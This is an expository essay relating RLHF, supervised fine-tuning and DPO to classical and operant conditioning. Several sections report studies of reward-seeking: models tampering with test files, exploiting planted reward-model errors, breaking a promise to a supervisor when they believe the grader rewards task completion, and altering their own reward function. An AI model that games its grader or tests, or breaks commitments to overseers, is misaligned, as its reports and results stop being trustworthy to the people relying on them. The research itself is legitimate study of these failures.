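In a discussion titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that reward can be a model's optimization target, using the example of a choice between two levers. Suppose developers use REINFORCE to train a simple network that takes no input, and only the left lever gives a reward. The network learns to choose left. If they then stop training and swap the rewards, it keeps choosing left. A recurrent network, which carries information from one choice to the next, could behave differently if it were trained with its reward history as input. After a swap, it might pick the wrong lever five times and then switch, even though its weights are frozen.

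Arithmetic shows why it might take five failures to switch levers. Suppose the good lever gives a reward half the time, the bad lever never does, and the odds against the levers having been swapped start at 20 to 1. A failure is twice as likely if a swap has happened, so each failure halves the odds, to 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and finally 0.625 to 1. After the fifth failure, the other lever is the better choice. REINFORCE can train a network to behave as if it were doing this calculation, even though the algorithm doesn't contain it.

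Gwern's example shows that the training algorithm alone doesn't determine what the trained network pursues. It doesn't show that RLHF produces reward-seekers, because the recurrent network receives its rewards as input, whereas a model in standard RLHF doesn't. Models that work on long coding tasks are closer to the recurrent network, because they can run tests and get the results before they finish.

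### What a pretrained model already knows about reward

Turner's 2022 argument depended partly on timing. A robot that starts from scratch has no concept of reward, so early updates can't strengthen thoughts about it, and by the time it understands reward, other motives are already in place. Turner gave up this step in *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025). A language model learns about reward from text long before reinforcement learning begins, so some of its early reasoning may already concern reward, and training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022.

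He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a model into a reward optimizer by itself. He thinks most of what people call reward hacking, such as writing code that returns the answers a test expects, is finding an unintended way to complete a task. He also cites an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. One reader replied that caring about the literal reward seems quite natural for an AI, since many people would try stimulating their own reward systems if they could do it reliably.

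There is experimental support for the idea that reading matters. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, continued the pretraining of several Anthropic models on synthetic documents. Some of the documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and others described it as never doing so. None included an example of the behavior. The researchers then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat, with these results for the two most capable models:

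| Model and measure | Before | After "Claude hacks" documents | After "Claude never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reasoning about maximizing reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about maximizing reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Reasoning about reward rose far more steeply than hacking. Even the documents in which Claude never hacks slightly increased reasoning about reward, probably because some of them included the claim that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. The researchers used a large amount of text, up to 150 million tokens, and realistic post-training removed the most harmful effects and greatly weakened the others. But in a further experiment, they first trained models to be helpful, which left very little reward-seeking, and then trained them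 in a simple environment that encouraged hacking. The models trained on the "Claude hacks" documents ended up with substantially more reward-seeking than the others. This fits Turner's revised account, in which pretraining supplies the thoughts and reinforcement learning strengthens them.

These documents described how Claude behaves, however, so a model could have learned a role from them without pursuing reward. To find out whether reward is a goal for the model, researchers need to change the reward's value, or what earns it, and see whether the model's behavior changes accordingly.

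### How psychologists tell a habit from a goal

Psychologists faced the same question about rats. A trained rat might press the lever because it expects sugar, or because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing. The rat presses in either case, so watching it during training can't show which explanation is correct.

The standard solution, outcome devaluation, comes from Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a different food regardless of pressing. Away from the lever, they made the rats averse to one of the foods by pairing it with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Then they returned the rats to the lever and supplied no food. Rats averse to the food they had pressed for pressed less than rats averse to the other food. Illness had never followed a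 press, so the law of effect can't explain the difference. The rats must have learned that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad, and combined the two.

Rats show both goal-directed actions, which stop when their outcome loses value, and habits, which continue. In a more recent experiment, *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had become ill after eating sucrose pellets pressed a lever just as much as healthy rats when no pellets came, but pressed less once the pellets returned. Experimenters withhold the food during the main test because, if a rat tastes a disgusting pellet after each press, ordinary reinforcement is enough to reduce its pressing, whatever it expects.

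*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a similar test for language-model agents. Researchers would train an agent by consequences and then devalue the outcome, either by setting its reward to zero, unannounced, in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Freezing the weights during the test would serve the same purpose as withholding the food, since the agent could not learn anything new from its actions.

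### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment so far. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, tested whether changing a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards would change its behavior. Telling the model in a prompt works badly, because a capable model may recognize a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. So they trained the model on thousands of synthetic memos, articles and transcripts that treated the new belief as fact. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on it, so the model had no behavior to copy.

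Their early attempts ran into a problem. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then gave it documents in which European law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A shift toward the grader's taste could likewise come from a model that only wants to please users and assumes they share it. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style X and users prefer style Y, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

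grader gap = rate of X when the grader prefers X − rate of X when the grader prefers Y

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained a model to please graders and measured a gap of 81 percentage points in favor of graders over users on short Python problems.

They then tested snapshots, called checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

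| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second at the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high at the late one. The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at close to the 87 percent rate, so the documents didn't teach it to do so, but believing that honesty is rewarded stopped it.

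The same trend appeared for harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's advantage over each other party grew across four checkpoints, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. So the later checkpoints weren't simply more responsive to whatever the documents said. Training that led models to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had rewarded two models for passing tests, and both had learned to tamper with the test files. The average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original.

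This is strong evidence against the idea that these models act purely from habit, because a habit wouldn't change in response to a document about what someone else rewards. But Adams and Dickinson made the food worthless, whereas Højmark and colleagues left the value of a good grade alone and changed which behavior earns it. The equivalent for a rat would be learning, outside the cage, that the other lever now delivers the pellets. A true devaluation test would involve persuading a model that its grade no longer matters to anything, then checking whether it still followed the grader.

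The results also don't settle whether a model pursues a good grade for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition covers both a model that values approval in itself and one that seeks it to protect some other objective, such as avoiding modification. Breaking the promise also completes the task, so it doesn't meet Turner's standard of choosing reward without the task. A case in a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), comes closer to that standard. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint answered 4. The researchers picked out this single transcript, so it shows that such behavior can happen but not how often.

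### How much weight the evidence can bear

Models sometimes write about graders even when no experimenter has changed their beliefs. On evaluations that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took an action aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. Turner warns that such reasoning is ambiguous, since "to get a higher reward" may be a loose way of saying "to do well". A model may also be aware of a grader without mentioning it. Anthropic monitored internal activity in Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

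A better sign is behavior that nobody has rewarded. Anthropic researchers trained a model on documents claiming that reward models make 52 specific errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which appeared only in the documents. Habit can't explain this, because the model had never been rewarded for exploiting those five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with a Llama model, an internal feature related to reinforcement learning was active while the model exploited the errors. The researchers deliberately trained both models to behave this way, so the results show that training can produce this behavior, not that it usually does.

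Negative results are harder to interpret. If a model's behavior doesn't change after it reads the documents, it may be acting from habit, or it may not have absorbed the belief. Experimenters can check this in rats by offering them the food and seeing whether they eat it. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often answer direct questions about the new belief but failed to use it on a task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a related failure. Training a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior was meant to prevent broader misalignment if the model learned to hack, but it did not.

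The o3 evidence also comes from one training run in which graders checked work such as code, and Højmark and colleagues tested the model mostly on short programming tasks. RLHF for a chatbot gives the model fewer clues about its grader, because a user's question rarely comes with a test to pass. A model trained that way might depend more on habit, or it might have learned to seek raters' approval. None of these studies ran the test on a model trained only with RLHF.

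## The view that fine-tuning on examples is associative learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on answers that developers supply. During this training, the model writes no answers of its own and nobody scores it, so SFT looks more like classical conditioning than operant conditioning. The SFT update also has almost the same form as the best-known equation in research on classical conditioning. But SFT teaches the model what to say, whereas an animal in classical conditioning learns to predict what is about to happen.

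### Rothschild's argument

In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) argues that the success of AI supports a modest version of associationism, the view that learning consists of forming and adjusting links in response to experience. His argument starts from supervised learning, in which a system trains on inputs paired with correct outputs, such as photographs people have labeled "cat" or "non-cat".

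Developers have turned very different problems into supervised learning problems. For a language model, the next token in a text serves as the label, so nobody has to write one. For an image generator, developers add random noise to a picture and train the network to predict the noise. Chess is harder because the only feedback is a win or a loss after many moves. Temporal-difference learning handles this by training the program to predict how promising a position is, with the program's own later estimates as the targets. Some targets take much more work to produce than others, but in every case gradient descent makes small corrections that reduce an error.

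Associationists from Thorndike onward hoped to find one gradual learning mechanism that works across many kinds of task, and Rothschild thinks AI has shown that such a mechanism can be very powerful. Critics used to say that it could recognize patterns but never support structured thought, an objection that is now very hard to defend. Rothschild still calls the result modest. Transformers and other networks have built-in structure that no associationist imagined, and a trained model solving a problem looks more like a person reasoning than an animal responding to a bell. The argument applies to people only if AI turns out to be a useful model of human learning.

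Rothschild compares a network that learns to classify to classical conditioning, and a game-playing network trained by reward to operant conditioning. SFT trains a model to pick the right next token, which is a classification task, so it fits the comparison to classical conditioning.

Rothschild describes supervised learning as driven by "evaluative feedback", which blurs the difference between a correction and a score. A correction gives the learner the right answer, whereas a score only rates the answer the learner gave. RLHF uses both. The reward model trains on annotators' choices, which work as labels, and PPO's value network learns to predict the reward, so both are supervised. The policy-gradient step has only a score and no right answer to move toward. Rothschild's thesis therefore applies to the supervised parts of RLHF, but it explains SFT better.

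### The SFT update

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the preceding tokens in the supplied text, not from its own earlier predictions.

In the three-response example, suppose developers supply C, the best answer. The loss is −log P(C). Since P(C) is *e* to the power of C's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all three responses, the loss equals

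−(C's score) + log(e^(A's score) + e^(B's score) + e^(C's score))

The derivative of the second term with respect to any response's score is that response's probability. The first term adds −1 for C and nothing for the others. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its derivative, so with a learning rate of 1,

change in score = target − probability

where the target is 1 for the supplied response and 0 for the rest. The table sets one such step beside the average RLHF step from the same starting point.

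| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Change in score, SFT on C | −0.70 | −0.25 | +0.95 |
| Probability after SFT step | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average change in score, RLHF | −0.245 | +0.1625 | +0.0825 |
| Probability after RLHF step | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

One SFT step nearly quadruples the probability of C, which the model would have produced only once in twenty tries. Under RLHF, the model has to sample C before training can reward it. Two more SFT steps raise C's probability to 0.45 and then 0.65, with smaller corrections each time as the error shrinks.

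The update ignores how good the other answers are. B is correct and A is wrong, but each loses score in proportion to its probability, and the changes would be the same if B were the wrong one. (B's probability still rises, because A's score falls further.) Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe this in *GFT* as a lack of comparative feedback.

The update also moves the model toward giving each answer as often as it appears in the examples. If 60 percent of the example answers are C and 40 percent are B, the average update reaches zero when the model gives C 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. If one example in ten is the wrong answer, A, training pushes the model to give A one time in ten. This resembles Thorndike's law of exercise, under which repetition alone strengthens a response, except that SFT stops strengthening a response once the model's probability of giving it matches the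 response's frequency in the data.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model of how strongly each stimulus comes to signal an outcome, such as a shock. Navarro, in *RW1972*, sets out its two steps. First, the animal's prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the stimuli present. Then each of those stimuli changes by

α × β × (λ − prediction)

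where α reflects how noticeable the stimulus is, β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and λ is the most strength the outcome can support. The bracket is an error, the outcome minus the prediction.

The last layer of a language model works in a similar way. It computes each token's score by multiplying internal features by weights and adding up the results. By the chain rule, SFT changes the weight between a feature and a token by

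learning rate × the feature's activity × (target − probability)

The feature's activity corresponds to α, the target corresponds to λ, and all the active features share one error. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, note that the Rescorla-Wagner rule is mathematically equivalent to the delta rule, a method for training networks with a single layer of weights. Rescorla himself noted the similarity in 1988.

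The match with a language model is looser. Rescorla and Wagner compare the sum directly with the outcome, whereas a language model first turns its scores into probabilities, so tokens compete with one another. SFT also changes the many earlier layers that produce the last layer's input features, while the cues in Rescorla and Wagner's model stay fixed.

### Blocking

The strongest evidence that animals learn from errors, rather than from pairing alone, is blocking, an effect the psychologist Leon Kamin reported in 1968. An animal first learns that a light predicts a shock. Then the light and a tone come on together, followed by the same shock. The animal learns little about the tone, even after it has been paired with the shock many times.

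The rule explains this. Suppose α × β is 0.3 for both stimuli and λ is 1. The light's strength rises to 0.3 on the first trial, 0.51 on the second and 0.657 on the third, and reaches about 0.999 after 20 trials. When the tone then joins the light, the error is 0.001, so the tone gains only 0.0003 on that trial. If an animal gets both stimuli from the start, each one levels off at 0.5.

If a stronger shock raises λ to 1.5, the error rises to about 0.5 and the tone gains 0.15 in one trial. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes experiments that found this effect, called unblocking. In rats, stimulating dopamine neurons with light is enough to produce it.

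SFT should show something similar. If a model already gives the supplied answer a probability of 0.999 because of one cue in the prompt, there is almost no error left from which it can learn about a second cue that always appears beside the first. If a developer later removes the first cue, the second might do nothing. This follows from the arithmetic of the last layer, but whether it holds in a large network depends on how much the model's internal representations of the two cues overlap.

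The animal evidence is also mixed. Another group failed to reproduce blocking in 15 experiments, though Seraganian (2022) attributes the failures to their methods in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*. The Rescorla-Wagner model also fails to predict latent inhibition, in which an animal that has repeatedly heard a tone with no consequence is later slower to learn that the tone signals food. In the model, those early trials produce no error, so they should not affect later learning.

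The rule describes some human learning from labels. In a 1988 experiment that Siegel and Allan summarize, people learned to diagnose imaginary patients with one of two diseases, one common and one rare. Patients with a certain symptom were equally likely to have either disease, yet people who saw that symptom chose the rare one more often. A simple network trained with the delta rule produced the same error. The task is about as close as psychology comes to SFT, since participants saw a case and had to name it correctly.

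### Does supervised learning happen in nature?

In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature". He argued that animals see which events follow others, and what follows their own actions, but nobody shows them the action they should have taken. Patel objected that people go to school, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that no one could work out how to hunt seals in the Arctic without copying their elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to learning by trial and error and by prediction, which people share with other animals.

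Rothschild agrees that animals don't receive labeled examples in nature, but suggests that brains may construct their own. If the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, what it then senses can serve as the label. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, is a good candidate for this kind of learning. *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the Marr-Albus-Ito theory, in which nerve fibers called climbing fibers carry an error signal that adjusts the connections producing a movement, and then proposes a rival theory. Sutton's claim is therefore probably too strong as a description of what happens inside the brain. It is more plausible as a claim about what an animal gets from its environment, because the error signal comes from the animal's own attempt to move, whereas SFT provides a finished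 answer that the model never attempted.

Sutton's second point is harder to answer. When Patel suggested that a language model predicts what comes next and updates when its prediction is wrong, Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what happens in the world in response. In classical conditioning, a dog that salivates at a metronome has predicted food, but its saliva doesn't produce any. When a language model predicts a token, a program can pick that token and add it to the reply, so the prediction becomes part of the model's behavior. The text in pretraining can fairly be called a world that the model learns to predict, but developers choose the text in SFT because they want the model to behave that way.

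SFT is hard to map onto Pavlov's experiment. The prompt could correspond to the metronome, but nothing corresponds to the food, a stimulus that already triggers the right response. In the traditional account of classical conditioning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "stimulus substitution", the response stays the same and only its trigger changes, whereas SFT can teach a response that the model almost never gave to anything. SFT does share one important feature with classical conditioning, which is that the next token arrives whatever the model would have said, just as the food arrives whether or not the dog salivates.

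### Moving the cat's paw

SFT might instead resemble imitation, or training in which the trainer moves an animal's limbs. Thorndike tried both in experiments he published in 1898.

Thorndike put two dogs where they could watch a third escape from a pen by jumping up and biting a cord. After every twenty or thirty demonstrations, he gave them a turn alone. They struggled, jumped and pawed, but never tried to bite the cord. He found no sign that his cats learned by imitation either, though he expected that primates could.

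To test whether cats could learn an act by being guided through it, Thorndike put a cat in a box that opened when it pulled a loop. After two minutes he reached in, took the cat's paw and pulled the loop down with it. The cat walked out and ate a piece of fish. He repeated this many times, leaving the cat alone after every ten or fifteen trials to see what it had learned. No animal that had failed to find the act by itself learned it this way. In another box, he used the cat's right paw to push a button that opened the door. The cats that learned to escape used their own methods, such as clawing at the top of the button or pushing it with the nose, and they learned no faster than cats without help.

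Another of Thorndike's comparisons shows this more clearly. Three cats entered a box through its door, escaped and ate fish, and after 18 to 37 rounds each began to walk in unprompted. He dropped three others in through a hole in the top. They escaped the same way and got the same fish, but after 50 to 75 rounds none walked in unprompted. He concluded that an animal can't learn to do something unless it has had the impulse to do it.

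His conclusion doesn't hold for every species. In the 1970s, trainers taught a chimpanzee named Nim signs partly by molding and guiding his hands. People can also learn from guidance. In *Proprioceptive short-term memory in passive motor learning* (2023), participants reproduced a set path clearly better after a robot had moved their forearms along it 30 times.

Human learning of this kind is often weaker than learning by doing. *Short-Term Reproduction of Active Movement with Visual Feedback and Passive Movement* (2024) found that passive practice taught the frequency of a two-handed movement as well as active practice did, but active practice was better for the timing between the hands. In *Visuomotor learning by passive motor experience*, Sakamoto and Kondo (2015) found that moving people's arms for them had a real but limited effect on their later reaching, and that the effect was too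 fragile to become a lasting memory.

SFT works without a reward, whereas Thorndike's cats failed to learn when he guided their paws, even though he gave them fish. This is probably because a language model gives every possible token some probability, so any supplied answer is one the model could have produced. Backpropagation can then work out how to change each weight to make that answer more likely. When Thorndike moved a cat's paw, the movement came from his arm, and the cat's own command to pull the loop may never have been active. SFT directly adjusts the model's equivalent of that command.

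### SFT written as a policy gradient

A defender of the operant view might answer that SFT is just reinforcement learning with a fixed reward. The REINFORCE update is exactly the SFT update when the reward is 1, the baseline is 0, and the supplied answer replaces the sampled one. For C, both are −0.70, −0.25 and +0.95.

But the "reward" of 1 in SFT doesn't behave like a reward. In RLHF, subtracting a constant baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update. In SFT, where the answers are supplied, a baseline of 0.5 halves the update, a baseline of 1 cancels it, and a baseline of 2 trains the model away from the example. The 1 is part of the learning rate, not a consequence of anything the model did, so there is no contingency between behavior and reward.

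In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe a version in which the model does sample its own responses. A response gets a reward of 1 if it matches the supplied answer exactly and 0 otherwise, and training then divides the update by the response's probability. In the example, the model produces C once in twenty samples. The update for that sample is multiplied by 20 and changes the scores by −14, −5 and +19, while the other nineteen samples leave the scores unchanged. The average change is again −0.70, −0.25 and +0.95.

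That procedure would count as operant if anyone ran it, because the model emits a response and the consequence depends on that response. Wu and colleagues offer it only as a way to analyze SFT. A real answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and the model is so unlikely to write it word for word that it would effectively never be rewarded. The two calculations give the same average, but the sampling version could never reach it in practice.

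Wu and colleagues think the division by probability is a problem because it produces very large updates for answers to which the model assigns low probability. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies the loss for each token by the model's probability of that token. On a small math model, ordinary SFT raised average accuracy across five benchmarks from 15.9 to 18.0 percent, while dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 31.6 percent.

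If the three-response example treats each response as a single token, the new update for C is 0.05 times the old one, or −0.035, −0.0125 and +0.0475. This is exactly the average REINFORCE update when C earns a reward of 1 and the other responses earn nothing. A developer could therefore produce the average effect of an operant schedule without the model generating any responses. The method also shares a weakness of operant learning, since it barely raises C's probability, even though C is the answer the model most needs to learn.

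## Direct preference optimization: reinforcement learning in another form, or learning from comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also trains a model on supplied responses, but in pairs labeled to show which response to the prompt is better. It is derived from the goal of RLHF, and under certain assumptions the two methods produce the same model. In the usual form of DPO, however, the model writes nothing during training, so nobody judges its behavior. DPO therefore resembles operant reinforcement much less in its training process than in its result.

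### Running the optimum backward

In RLHF, the best trade-off between reward and the penalty for leaving the reference model gives each response the probability

P = P_ref × e^(reward / β) / Z

RLHF goes from rewards to probabilities. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, go the other way. Dividing by P_ref, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

reward = β log(P / P_ref) + β log Z

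Apart from the last term, a response's reward is just a measure of how much more likely the response is under the best model than under the reference model. The last term looks like trouble, since Z is a sum over every possible response. But Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model of annotators' choices uses only the difference between two rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other removes Z and leaves

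margin = β log(P₁ / P₁ref) − β log(P₂ / P₂ref)

P(annotator prefers response 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−margin)

This holds in the three-response example. With β = 1, the penalized optimum gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. C rose from 0.05 to 0.21, a log ratio of 1.44, and A fell from 0.70 to 0.40, a log ratio of −0.56. The margin is 2, which equals the difference between C's reward and A's.

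These equations describe the best model. DPO applies them to the model in training, and adjusts its weights until the choices they predict match the ones annotators made. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current margin gives to the annotator's choice:

loss = log(1 + e^−margin)

where the margin is that of the preferred response over the rejected one. The quantity β log(P / P_ref) acts as an implicit reward, so the language model doubles as its own reward model.

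### A push that fades as the pair is learned

By the chain rule, one training step on a pair changes the model's weights by

learning rate × β × w × (gradient of log P(preferred) − gradient of log P(rejected))

where w = 1 / (1 + e^margin), the probability that the model's current margin gives to the opposite choice. When the model ranks the pair wrongly, w is close to 1. As the margin grows, w shrinks toward 0. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this multiplier could make the model degenerate.

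Suppose an annotator prefers C to A, with β and the learning rate both 1. Training starts at the reference model, so the margin is 0 and w is 0.5. The gradient of log P(C) with respect to the three scores is −0.70, −0.25 and +0.95, the same as the SFT update. The gradient of log P(A) is +0.30, −0.25 and −0.05. Subtracting gives −1, 0 and +1, and multiplying by w gives −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Repeating the step on the same pair produces this sequence:

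| Steps taken | Margin | w | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

B's probability rises even though nobody judged B, and it would rise just as much if B were nonsense. B's score stays the same, but lowering A's score frees up probability, and on the first step B gets more of that probability than C does.

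If annotators always preferred C, the margin would keep growing, but more and more slowly. If instead they prefer C to A 88 percent of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the change in C's score, averaged over their choices, is 0.88 minus the share the model currently predicts. The change in A's score is equal and opposite. The Rescorla-Wagner rule is also based on an outcome minus a prediction. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves more generally that a step makes a response more likely when its true win rate in comparisons exceeds the rate the model implies. A response that never appears in the data gets no signal.

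In the example, learning stops at a margin of 2, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. These match the RLHF optimum exactly, but only because B's reward happens to lie halfway between the other two. If B had a reward of 0, like A, the RLHF optimum would be 0.53, 0.19 and 0.28, but DPO on the same pair would still leave B at 0.39.

### The case for calling it reinforcement learning

With enough comparisons, including some that involve B, the result no longer depends on luck. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves that if reward learning has a best solution, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar equivalence when training finds the exact optimum, the reward model and the language model can express the same set of rewards, and the language model can represent the best policy.

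Real models often break these conditions. InstructGPT, for example, paired a reward model of 6 billion weights with a language model of 175 billion. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show that, with unlimited data, DPO does at least as well as RLHF if only the reward model is too limited, because DPO doesn't use a separate reward model. If only the language model is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, because it can still learn the right rewards and search for the best policy the language model can represent. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) disputes the equivalence itself, arguing that DPO's target is not the distribution that Rafailov and colleagues gave.

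The updates are also similar. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes a form of REINFORCE in which the model writes two responses and each one's reward serves as the other's baseline. If the model writes C and A, C has an advantage of 2 and A has an advantage of −2. Averaging the two updates changes the scores by −1, 0 and +1, which is the same direction as DPO's update and twice the size. The multiplier in this form of REINFORCE is half the difference in reward, whereas DPO's is the model's remaining error about the pair.

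So DPO can fairly claim to pursue RLHF's goal. It doesn't follow that it is operant.

SFT on examples of A, B and C in the proportions 40, 39 and 21 would also reach RLHF's optimum. It would still not be operant conditioning, because conditioning describes how learning proceeds and an optimum describes only where it ends.

### Discrimination training without the response

DPO usually trains on data collected before training begins. Rafailov and colleagues trained one model on 170,000 dialogues, each ending in a pair of responses from a large model whose identity they did not know. In their summarization test, the pairs came from a model other than the one being trained, though it had been trained in a similar way. Their general recipe samples the pairs from the reference model, which may be an earlier version of the model being trained. Even then, the labels apply to responses the model wrote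 in the past, and Zhao and colleagues count such replayed responses as off-policy.

This procedure doesn't depend on the model's current behavior. If the model stopped giving answer A, the dataset would still contain A, labeled as the loser. The size of each update depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the answers, but a probability is only a disposition to act, and the model generates no answers during training.

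The nearest animal parallel is probably discrimination training, in which a pigeon might get grain for pecking a red key but not a green one, until it pecks only the red key. DPO keeps the two alternatives and the difference in their value but has no equivalent of the peck. For a pigeon, that would leave a Pavlovian procedure in which red predicts grain and green doesn't. The parallel fails in one respect, because the pigeon's keys are things to look at, whereas the two responses in DPO are things for the model to write, so learning to tell them apart directly changes what it writes.

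DPO is still closer to operant conditioning than SFT is, because it uses a comparison. Adding the same constant to both implicit rewards changes nothing. This is also true of RLHF, but not of SFT. Lambert points out that the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative, so a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

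The loss depends only on the margin. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) lists three ways the margin can grow: the preferred response becomes more likely, the rejected one becomes less likely, or both become less likely and the rejected one falls further. In the last case, the probability goes to responses outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement.

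It can't happen to C in the three-response example, because training adjusts each score separately there. In a real model, responses share internal features. Suppose the last layer describes each word by two numbers, one for how negative it is and one for how sweeping. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). A word's score is found by multiplying each number by the activity of the matching feature and adding the results, and training can change only those activities.

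Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the activity in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, −1). This makes the model less sweeping, as intended, but also less negative. The table shows the result of one DPO step with β and the learning rate both set to 1. The last column shows an average policy-gradient step at the same learning rate, with rewards of 2 for "No", 1 for "Never" and 0 for "Yes".

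| Word | Before | After DPO step | After policy-gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Never | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Average reward | 1.50 | 0.90 | 1.57 |

DPO has lowered its loss, since "No" is now more than five times as likely as "Never", up from twice as likely. But the model now usually answers "Yes". The policy gradient barely separates the two refusals on this step, though it nearly eliminates "Yes" because the model sometimes produces that answer and gets a low reward for it.

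RLHF can also make a well-rewarded response rarer, as when B displaced C, but there the probability went to another response that was earning reward. DPO doesn't ensure this. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that lowering the DPO loss is not guaranteed to raise the expected reward. The penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't help much either. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) explains that measuring RLHF's penalty requires samples from the current model. DPO uses the reference model only on the two responses in each pair, so the probability of "Yes" can rise from 10 to 51 percent without affecting the loss.

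Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, even when they trained on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They call displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

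In their most worrying experiment, they tried to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model preferred refusals to compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so for over 70 percent of the prompts both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. Training on a model's own earlier responses did not prevent this drop.

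Razin and colleagues attribute displacement to pairs whose two responses have similar representations inside the model. They sum the model's internal activations across each response's tokens and measure how closely the two sums align. Pairs with the highest scores produced the most displacement, while the number of differences in the text did not predict it. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the collapse in refusals. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusals less.

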